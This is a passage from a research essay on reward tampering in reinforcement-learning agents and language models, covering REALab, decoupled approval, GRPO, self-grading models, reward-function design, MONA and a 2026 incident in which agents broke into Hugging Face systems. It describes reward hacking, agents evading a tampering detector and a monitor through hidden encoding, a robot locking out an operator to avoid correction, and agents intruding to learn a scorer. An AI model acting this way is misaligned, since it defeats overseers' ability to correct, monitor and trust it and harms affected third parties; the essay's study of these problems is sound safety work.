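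Van Seijen and colleagues then tried MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps. At its best setting, MuZero lost the equivalent of about 2,200 training steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns values without a model. Raising the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

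MuZero's network was still learning during this test, so the frozen estimate in the thought experiment would be a harder case. Van Seijen and colleagues weren't sure why MuZero failed to switch immediately, but *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) offers a partial explanation. MuZero computes value targets only for states it visits, so new experience near one goal doesn't directly correct the estimates for states far away.

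In board games, a planner can have the new rules from the start. In Hex, a player wins by connecting two opposite sides of the board, while in Misère Hex the player who does so loses. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, had AlphaZero-style programs trained on one variant of a game play another without retraining, against opponents trained on that second variant. When the winning condition or the shape of the board changed, the transferred programs won significantly more than 0 per cent of their games in only a few cases.

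A program could lose nearly every game because it still pursued the old aim or because it pursued the new one badly, so these results don't measure its aim precisely. They show that searching with the new rules was not enough to make up for a network trained on the old ones. Another 20 hours of training brought many of the transferred programs up to or above their opponents' level. A few still lost most of their games, especially when the winning condition had changed or the new board was smaller.

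### The winning condition and the signal

Turner and Gwern also mean different things by "reward". Gwern means the result of the game under the simulator's rules. Turner lists winning among the things that may only have correlated with AlphaZero's reward, so he must mean the signal that updates the network. The two always match in normal training, so it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

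Suppose a fault in the training computer records every win for Black as a win for White. AlphaZero's value network learns from these records, so it comes to rate positions where Black is about to win as good for White. But when a simulated line ends in a win for Black, AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game and scores it correctly. Deeper search would take more lines to the end of the game, so AlphaZero's choice of move would depend more on the actual winning condition and less on the faulty reward signal.

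Gwern's argument is strongest for the winning condition. With exact rules and enough search, AlphaZero would play to win whatever its value network had learned. But the argument is no reason to expect AlphaZero to pursue the reward signal, which its search cannot represent.

With unlimited search, a planner with a learned model pursues whatever reward its model predicts, since it has no exact winning condition to converge on. Two robots could have equally good models of the corridor but predict reward differently. One predicts a reward of 0.5 for working and no reward elsewhere, and the other predicts that its reward will be whatever number the computer sends. Both predictions fit every step of honest work, and Cohen's argument rests on this ambiguity. With unlimited search, the first robot stays at its station and the second walks to the keyboard. More search makes each robot better at pursuing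 the reward it predicts but doesn't change the prediction, which, as Byrnes's account suggests, depends on where training assigned the credit.

Gwern's argument would need another premise to show that a planner seeks the signal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers one in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training would then select for systems that choose actions by expected reward. Suppose the computer gives 0.51 per step for work that only looks finished and 0.50 for work that is finished. A robot that predicts the signal can get 2 per cent more reward than one that finishes the work.

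Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replies that an agent may learn other goals before it has explored enough to find such differences. Training can favour following the signal only where that has brought more reward than doing the task. If the computer's signal has matched the robot's work at every step so far, both approaches have brought the same reward, and the keyboard makes no difference until the robot tries it. But a robot that had learned from small faults at the work station to predict the computer's number might make the same kind of prediction at the keyboard, without ever having been there.

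## Evidence of reward tampering in trained agents and language models

In a few experiments, researchers have made it possible for trained agents to tamper with their reward channel, and the agents often did. But an experiment bears on the objection from search depth only if it also shows whether a learned value estimate led the agent to the channel, and how many steps away the channel was.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

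Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel. In its three-dimensional world, two blocks store the reward as the difference between their positions along one axis. To record a new reward, the scoring program moves one of them, the offset block. The agent can push, carry or throw both. Moving the offset block makes the next reading wrong, while moving the other, the base block, makes every later reading wrong because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's old position.

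The main task is to collect apples. Small apples in a large room give a reward of 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door gives 10 and ends the episode. The agent unlocks the door by standing on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. Their standard agent, based on R2D2, does no search. It learns a value for each action in each state and, apart from some exploration, takes the action with the highest value. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever more than 10 away from the true figure. The standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes, and its average true return was 1.0. An agent that learned from a reward it couldn't alter had an average true return of 14.8. This second agent also disturbed the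 blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them.

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. It simulated nothing before acting, so only its learned values could have made going to the blocks look better than collecting the apples nearby. This is the clearest evidence that a value estimate can lead an agent to its reward channel without any search.

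However, the agent had an easier problem than the robot in the corridor. Random actions often shifted the blocks in a way that corrupted the readings for the rest of an episode, so the agent could discover the effect by accident. Tampering also raised recorded returns to roughly 300 times their normal size. Uesato and colleagues think these large returns made training unstable, and the tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three training runs.

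They also trained a neural network to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability was above one half. The detector caught every episode in which a separate, standard agent tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time, much as the robot would learn to wait for its operator to leave. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without the detector ending the episode.

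### Judging a different action from the one taken

Uesato and colleagues then replaced reward with approval. A supervisor rates each action with all its later consequences in mind, and the agent, using a discount factor of 0, learns to take the action with the highest expected rating. In the experiments, the supervisor was a value network that had trained on the secure reward. An agent could therefore learn to unlock the door for the large apple without valuing anything beyond its next rating, because that rating already accounted for later consequences. The network's ratings gave no credit for moving the blocks, because doing so had never changed the reward it trained on.

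But the ratings still reached the agent through the blocks. Agents trained on approval had no reason to go out of their way to reach a block, so they collected apples until their path took them next to one, then picked it up to raise the next reading. They tampered in 18 to 26 per cent of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 78 per cent for the standard agent. The drop suggests that the standard agent was drawn to the blocks in large part because it counted later rewards. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the two kinds of agent differed in their feedback as well as their discount factor.

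Decoupled approval is meant to remove the remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust only the action the agent asked about.

A two-action example from the paper shows why this helps. The supervisor rates the good action 1 and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent asks about the action it takes, the good action scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and tampers half the time, tampering adds 5 on average to either action's rating. The good action then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours the good action.

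For policy-gradient methods, the inflation cancels exactly on average. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) its honest rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k | s) the direction of change that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Splitting off E[c] is valid only if the inflation doesn't depend on k, which is why the agent draws the two actions separately.

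| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with a secure reward. Q-learning needed a further correction. During training, an agent often asks about tampering in the same periods when it often tampers, so high ratings and questions about tampering tend to coincide even though neither causes the other. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. They tested this in the two-action example, using random starting values. With the correction, the agent preferred the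 good action at more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

The guarantee fails if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering, as it might if the agent persuaded its supervisor that tampering was good. Suppose the extra 10 points arrive only when the agent asks about the tampering action. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 10p for tampering and 1 for the good action, so training favours tampering once p is above 10 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling might still work if the agent's chance of choosing such an action were small enough at each step.

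Both papers also warn about agents that choose among high-level actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller. A single choice could then set off a long sequence of movements that ends in tampering, and even an agent with a discount factor of 0 might make that choice. Language models can choose high-level actions of this kind.

### Language models without a value network

Reinforcement learning for language models treats writing as a sequence of actions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of one) or a longer segment. The reward is 0 until the end of the answer, then 1 if the answer is correct.

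PPO, for years the usual training method, uses a critic that predicts from a half-written answer how it will turn out. Shan and colleagues say that PPO has fallen out of favour because an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train for a large language model. Many developers instead use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer i, with reward r_i, the score

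A_i = (r_i − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then applies each answer's score to every token in it, whether or not the token affected the result.

Unlike the methods that learn values, GRPO would give every step of the robot's long walk the same credit. Suppose the robot trains on 200-step episodes without discounting, so that working throughout earns 100 and leaving for the keyboard at once earns 160. If the robot goes to the keyboard in one episode of a group of 16 and works in the other 15, the trip gets an advantage of +3.87 and each working episode gets −0.26. All 40 steps of the walk receive the full +3.87, so no value has to spread back along the corridor, and it doesn't matter that the robot usually turns round. But the robot still has to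 reach the keyboard once before GRPO can reinforce the trip.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a critic is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, and that the critic's task is especially hard when that model reasons at length. Such a model often revises what it has written, so a partial answer gives little information about the final one.

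DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at the common setting λ = 0.95 but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. The parameter λ controls how far PPO relies on the critic's predictions for later states. At λ = 1, and with no discounting, those predictions cancel out, and the score for the action at step t is

A_t = final reward − V̂(s_t)

The critic then supplies only a baseline. A baseline can make learning faster and more reliable, but as Shan and colleagues point out, it doesn't change on average what training rewards. A critic in this role therefore adds no incentive to tamper beyond what the reward already provides. This is a major difference from MuZero, where the value estimate at a leaf directly affects the choice of action.

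### Search and critics in newer systems

Researchers have also used a language model's critic the way MuZero uses its value network. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses the critic left over from PPO training to score the leaves of a tree search over text. DeepSeek tried tree search with a value model while developing R1 and lists it among its unsuccessful attempts, but cautions that its failures don't show such methods can't work.

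*DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training and adds text in blocks of 256 tokens. An answer can be at most 16,384 tokens long, so the tree can be about 64 steps deep if a step is a block, or 16,384 if a step is a token. A limit on a language model's search depth therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as a step.

Other researchers have tried to improve the critic. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), VAPO keeps PPO's critic and is designed to correct its bias on long texts. To test whether larger critics were better, Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed language model would solve a mathematics problem from a partial solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between training runs. Shan and colleagues think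 a network that has to output its estimate immediately can't do enough sequential computation to evaluate a partial solution.

Their own critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. They also give it the size of the model it is judging and that model's recent success rate. GPT-5, though a much stronger model, judged poorly when it had too little information about the model that would finish the solution. The robot in the corridor had the same on-policy problem. Training with the new critic brought larger gains in mathematics than training with an ordinary critic or with none.

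These results don't settle whether language models need critics. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites an analysis in which GRPO implicitly calculates something like a value, but it also cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that a group average generally can't replace a critic in assigning credit over time.

### Plans written as text

A language model without a value network can predict distant outcomes only through its policy or through reasoning that it writes out. That reasoning can be long. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem from 2024 mathematics competitions, and each token was an action.

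A written plan can also be much shorter than the actions it describes. "Go to the keyboard and raise the reward" is one sentence, but it stands for 40 steps of walking followed by typing. If a language model compared such sentences and a separate controller carried out the one it chose, the keyboard would be one search step away. The model could infer from general knowledge that doubling its reward is worth 40 steps without reward. It might do this without ever having visited the keyboard, although its reasoning about an unfamiliar situation could be wrong.

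The objection from search depth is weak for such a system because it depends on the planner's steps being small compared with the takeover.

A system without a critic can still learn to exploit its reward. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek used neural networks to score helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on these scores could lead to reward hacking. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the model did not alter the scoring networks.

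### A model that grades its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave language models direct control of their reward. It trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. There were three training conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

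When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, both were about 0.20. The average gap between the model's grade and the external score was 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Since the prompts were the same in both conditions, the difference of 0.37 measures the effect of control over the reward better than the full 0.92 does. The other 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the external score measures how closely the words match a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low.

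Models sometimes still did the task while tampering. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. The gap was also much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. The paper suggests that models inflate their grades sooner on ambiguous tasks because honest work there looks less likely to earn reward.

No value network led these models to tamper. Training compared each reward with a running average of recent rewards, a single number that can't distinguish one situation from another. The models didn't need foresight either, because they only had to write a high grade when asked for one. The paper proves that if tampering is always available and always pays the maximum of 1, while the task pays at most r_task per step, then choosing to tamper now is worth more than choosing the task by at least

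1 − r_task

at every discount factor, including 0. In the robot's terms, the keyboard is at the work station. The experiment shows that ordinary training will find tampering if it is immediate and free, but a distant keyboard is a different problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much longer case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another over several days, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by learning how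 the test's automated scorer worked so that they could pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The incident shows that agents can pursue control of their scoring through a long series of actions, which the smaller experiments couldn't establish. The agents' goals are less clear. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. But some of these agents believed they already faced disqualification and so had little to lose.

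The agents' written reasoning shows them working out what to do, but it can't show how training produced the aim. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to find this out by checking how often similar behaviour occurred during training, and by using experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Isolating the value estimate

The evidence for tampering is now much stronger than the evidence that value estimates lead to it.

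| Case | Did learned values choose the actions? | What tampering required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent of Uesato and colleagues | Yes, without search | Walking to a block and moving it |
| Self-grading language models | No | Writing one high grade |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Not established | Several days of work by many agents |

None of these cases involves a planner like MuZero. Researchers could test one in a world like REALab by placing the blocks at a known distance and separately varying the search depth and how the leaf values are trained. The results might resemble the robot's. If the robot's leaf values are optimal for the reward that arrives from the computer, it leaves for the keyboard at any search depth. If they are optimal for a secure record of its work, but its world model still predicts the computer's reward, it stays at work unless it searches at least 137 steps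 ahead. If two such planners behaved very differently at the same shallow depth, that would show that the value estimate was responsible.

The test would also need a planner that had never tampered. Uesato and colleagues' standard agent could learn from blocks it had disturbed by accident, and the self-grading models had hundreds of rounds to learn that high grades were rewarded. An agent that could do lasting damage on its first attempt would have to be safe before it had any such experience, so researchers would need to know the value its network assigns to a reward channel it has never touched.

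## Training targets that leave out the gains from tampering

A designer doesn't have to measure that value if the training target fixes it in advance. The robot goes to the keyboard because its value estimate counts all the reward the computer sends, including reward the robot typed in itself. A designer could choose a different target that gives control of the computer no value, and still keep the discount factor at 0.99 so that the robot works toward distant results.

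### Scoring the future with the present reward function

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Such a program might increase its reward by changing that function, so he proposed that it judge imagined futures with the reward function it had at the time of planning. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and think Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem.

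Let θ_t stand for the settings of the reward function at step t, and R(s; θ) for the reward that a function with settings θ gives in state s. At step k, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of

R(s_(k+1); θ_(k+1)) + R(s_(k+2); θ_(k+2)) + …

so it can gain by changing the later settings. An agent of Schmidhuber's kind maximizes

R(s_(k+1); θ_k) + R(s_(k+2); θ_k) + …

It can't gain by changing θ_k, because those settings are already in the past when it acts.

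Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct reward settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead, but it switches to the correct settings if the agent passes the user. Two other tiles each flip a setting between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. A standard agent gets the most reward by making both settings +1 and collecting all the diamonds and rocks.

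An agent that plans with the present function gains nothing from those tiles, but its objective changes whenever the function does. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while, pass the user, and then clear the rocks out to make room for diamonds. If the agent takes such changes into account when it plans, it foresees that meeting the user will make it stop collecting rocks, which is a worse outcome under its present function. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores such changes, it plans as though it would follow its present function to the end. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

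Suppose the robot's operator will come in ten steps to change the reward function so that it rewards work at a second station instead of the first. The robot could keep the operator out for good by spending one step locking the door. A robot that accounts for the change expects 49.5 in reward by its present function if it locks the door, but only 4.8, from the ten remaining steps, if it leaves the door open, so it locks the door. A robot that ignores the change expects 49.5 with the door locked and 50 with it open, so it keeps working.

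The type of value estimate may determine which of these robots a designer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa, which learns on-policy values, take changes into account, while Q-learning, which bootstraps from the best action, ignores them. On-policy values kept the robot from starting down the corridor, but in this case they could give it a reason to resist correction.

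An agent that ignores changes to its reward function lacks a motive to alter that function only if two conditions hold. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not its own settings. The first condition fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

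The robot's present reward function gives 0.5 for each step of work and nothing for a step at the keyboard. The keyboard position still has a value of 33.4, because the robot can walk back and resume work. Going to the keyboard and back has a value of 22.4, compared with 50 for staying at work. The robot therefore stays at work at any search depth, provided that its leaf values are also based on this function.

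Leaving out the gains from tampering takes some care in a planner with a short search. The agents that Everitt and colleagues write in pseudo-code predict every plan to the end of the episode, so they don't need to estimate the value of what comes after the search. A five-step planner does need that estimate, and training has to recalculate the reward for every recorded state with the current reward function. If training reused the rewards originally received, one accidental stay at the keyboard would bring the gain from tampering back into the estimate. A legitimate change to the reward function also makes the old estimate out of date. Until retraining has carried the new rewards back to the value estimates of earlier states, the planner may keep pursuing the old rewards, as it did when someone disconnected the keyboard.

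A robot that ignores changes to its reward function also has no motive to guard against accidental changes. If a fault makes the function give a reward of 1 per step for standing at the keyboard, that becomes the robot's current reward function, and the robot goes to the keyboard. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets the user change it.

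### False inputs to an unaltered function

An agent can also feed its reward function false data instead of changing the function. In a second grid world, the agent and its reward function see only four tiles near the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond that stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

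Planning with the present function doesn't prevent this, because that function also counts faked work. Suppose the robot's computer judged its work from a camera, and a photograph 40 steps away would make the camera show work worth 1 per step forever. Going to the photograph would be worth 66.9, the same as going to the keyboard.

Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the camera image, an idea they take from Bill Hibbard. An agent with a picture of a diamond on its lens still has to predict what it will see once the picture comes off, so it has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds. A reward function that reads these beliefs correctly can avoid rewarding the fakes. If the function misreads some beliefs, the agent can get undeserved reward by acquiring those beliefs.

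A designer would have to change MuZero to use this method, because MuZero doesn't learn to predict future images. If fake diamonds bring the same reward as real ones, little in its training makes the internal state distinguish them. Further training can also change how a network encodes its beliefs. The numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably a diamond" before an update and "probably a rock" after it, and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

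### Reward as evidence

A designer can keep the reward signal and change what the agent uses it for. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) assumes a true utility function u, unknown to the agent, that gives the worth of every state. A judge looks at the state and gives the agent a reward equal to the state's worth. The agent uses these rewards to learn which states are good, and it aims to bring about good states.

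Treating reward as evidence of value makes no difference on its own. Suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read +1. It would take that reading as proof that losing is good, so it expects a value of 1 from this plan. Everitt and Hutter show that, without a further rule, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

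Their rule compares two probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s, including any effect of a rigged sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that state s is really worth r, according to the agent's beliefs about u. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, B gives the reward +1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. The agent may still lose with an honest sensor, but that is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and it prefers the neutral position.

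The rule works because it stops the agent from planning to change its own mind in a chosen direction. After receiving r, the agent's belief in a candidate u is

C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Before acting, the agent averages its updated belief about u over the rewards it expects, weighted by B(r | s). If B and C are equal, they cancel, and the average is C(u), the belief it started with. Similarly, deciding to look in a fridge doesn't make it more likely that there is milk, even though looking can reveal whether there is. The expected value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about their worth, so rigging the reward doesn't increase it.

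The attraction for a designer is that the rule needs no list of forbidden ways to tamper. It does need a set of candidate utility functions with a starting probability for each, and the argument rests on three assumptions:

- B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one available action satisfies the rule.
- The sensor becomes dishonest only if the agent deliberately makes it so.

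Everitt and Hutter tried the method in a world of 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor behaviors. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor read the maximum reward of 3. For the constrained agent, they calculated the starting probabilities of ten candidate utility functions from two states known to have honest sensors. Under most settings, the rule then let the agent choose only states with an honest sensor.

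Their theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it would have to be extended to cover the robot, whose first 39 steps toward the keyboard break no rule. If the designer applied the rule only within a five-step search, but trained the leaf values on the reward the robot actually receives, the robot would still leave its work station. The rule would stop it one step from the keyboard, and it would stay near there without reward, because its leaf values would still be higher for nearby states than for states on the way back. To prevent this, the designer would also have to apply the rule when calculating the training targets.

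Learned predictions also never match exactly, so a designer would have to allow some difference between B and C, which might permit small amounts of tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the result holds under such approximations.

### Foresight from an overseer

Another approach takes long-term estimates out of the agent's training and has an overseer supply them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

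immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's judgment of how much the action helps the rest of the task. Training doesn't pass any later reward back to the action, and the overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards.

Approval here serves as the leaf value in a one-step search. If it equals the optimal value of the next state, choosing the best action amounts to solving Bellman's equation, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then behaves optimally. If approval is the value of an expert's behaviour, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that adds up several steps of reward before applying approval, which is the H-step objective with an overseer in place of the value network. The agent can therefore act on distant results only if the overseer foresees them.

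Suppose the robot's overseer rates each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of honest work from the next state. Working scores 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50, and a step into the corridor scores 0.99 × 49.5 = 49.0, so the robot stays. What the computer sends when the robot is at the keyboard can't change either score.

However, a robot that is already at the keyboard will stay there, because staying for one more step scores 1 + 0.99 × 33.4 = 34.1 and leaving scores 33.4. To make the robot leave, the overseer has to reduce the approval it gives to staying by at least 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent tampering that takes a single step. They advise designers to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

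### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

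The researchers trained the model on 649 problems, evaluated it on 500, and ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. It earned high rewards, but its code did poorly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better code. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this may have affected learning in subtle ways.

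The second task was to summarize a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to this limit and ordinary training exceeded it, although both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1.

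Ordinary training had taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, a teacher's income exceeded her expenses by only $355 a year. When she was Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low, but when she was English, it warned about her extremely low margin. Changing the nationalities in the applications greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but left the MONA model's score about the same.

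The third task involved a camera, a hole and two boxes on a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But it could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Pushing in the second box always increased the total reward, since the step penalties for a full 50-step episode added up to only half a point.

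The approval came from the value function of an agent that pushed in one box and stopped. A planner that counted one step of reward plus this approval behaved as intended, while planners that counted rewards further ahead learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step planner less reliable, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without tampering. These planners had no value network, so their search depth and objective horizon were the same. The result is therefore not evidence that a shallow search would make MuZero safe.

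The programming and loan tasks show that reward-trained language models can learn to set up a later reward without being told to, and that keeping later rewards out of the training of earlier steps prevents this. But each episode in those tasks had only two steps, and the researchers built all three tasks to make the exploit available. MONA also only stops training from reinforcing such plans, and a language model might already have learned them in earlier training.

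### The cost of relying on approval

An overseer can't approve a good action without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. Training on the results of games could reinforce such a move, but an overseer who thought it was a mistake would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could usually detect and correct.

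The robot has a similar loss if a better work station 40 steps away gives a reward of 1 per step for honest work. Unlike a low discount factor, the designs in this section can distinguish that station from the keyboard, but approval does so only if the overseer knows about the station.

| What scores the future | Does the robot go to the keyboard? | Does it go to the better station? |
|---|---|---|
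| Arriving reward, γ = 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Arriving reward, γ = 0.98 | No | No |
| Present reward function, γ = 0.99 | No | Yes |
| Approval from an overseer who knows about the station | No | Yes |
| Approval from an overseer who doesn't | No | No |

*(Each row considers the keyboard and the better station separately. The overseer also uses γ = 0.99.)*

### Is approval long-term value under another name?

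Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval has no clear safety advantage. If a designer knows the right reward function, the best approval to give is the optimal value of each action under that function. An agent that learns to predict this approval has to work out the same long-term consequences as one that learns from the rewards, so it may end up making the same long-term plans. The reverse also holds. For any approval function M, ordinary training on the reward

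R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

makes the same actions optimal.

In the robot example, the overseer's total score for working is 50, and the best score at the next step is also 50, so the formula gives an equivalent reward of 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. Stepping into the corridor scores 49.0, and the best score at the next step is 49.5, for walking straight back, so the equivalent reward is 0. The equivalent reward for staying at the keyboard is also 0 if the overseer gives no credit for what the computer sends. Training on these scores therefore has the same optimum as ordinary training on a secure record of the robot's work.

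Ngo accepts that the equivalence breaks down if the agent can interfere with its training. An agent with ordinary training will seek out places where it can inflate its reward, while one that learns only from the next rating has no reason to. He doubts that this matters much, because an agent is unlikely to come across such a place by accident if designers take basic precautions. An agent that tampers will probably have intended to, and he thinks designers should prevent that intention from arising. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly supports him, since the agents reasoned their way to the attack, but it also makes it harder to count on basic precautions.

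He also argues that approval can reward manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and a detailed enough prediction will include the propaganda. If the propaganda sways the overseer, the first paragraph gets a higher rating. An overseer who can't predict in such detail avoids this problem, but also can't reward the first steps of other detailed plans, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

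Rohin Shah, who later helped to develop MONA, agreed in the discussion that judging actions in advance is a handicap, and that training on approval needn't produce a short-sighted agent. He mainly replied that small errors in a reward function can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to, because people would not approve each step of a plan to take over the world, even if the plan served a goal they had set. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems, which would reduce the handicap.

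Turner made the related point that approval would produce a dangerous plan only if many more or less independent judgments all favoured it. Ngo answered that the judgments are not independent if the overseer bases them all on the same prediction of where the plan leads.

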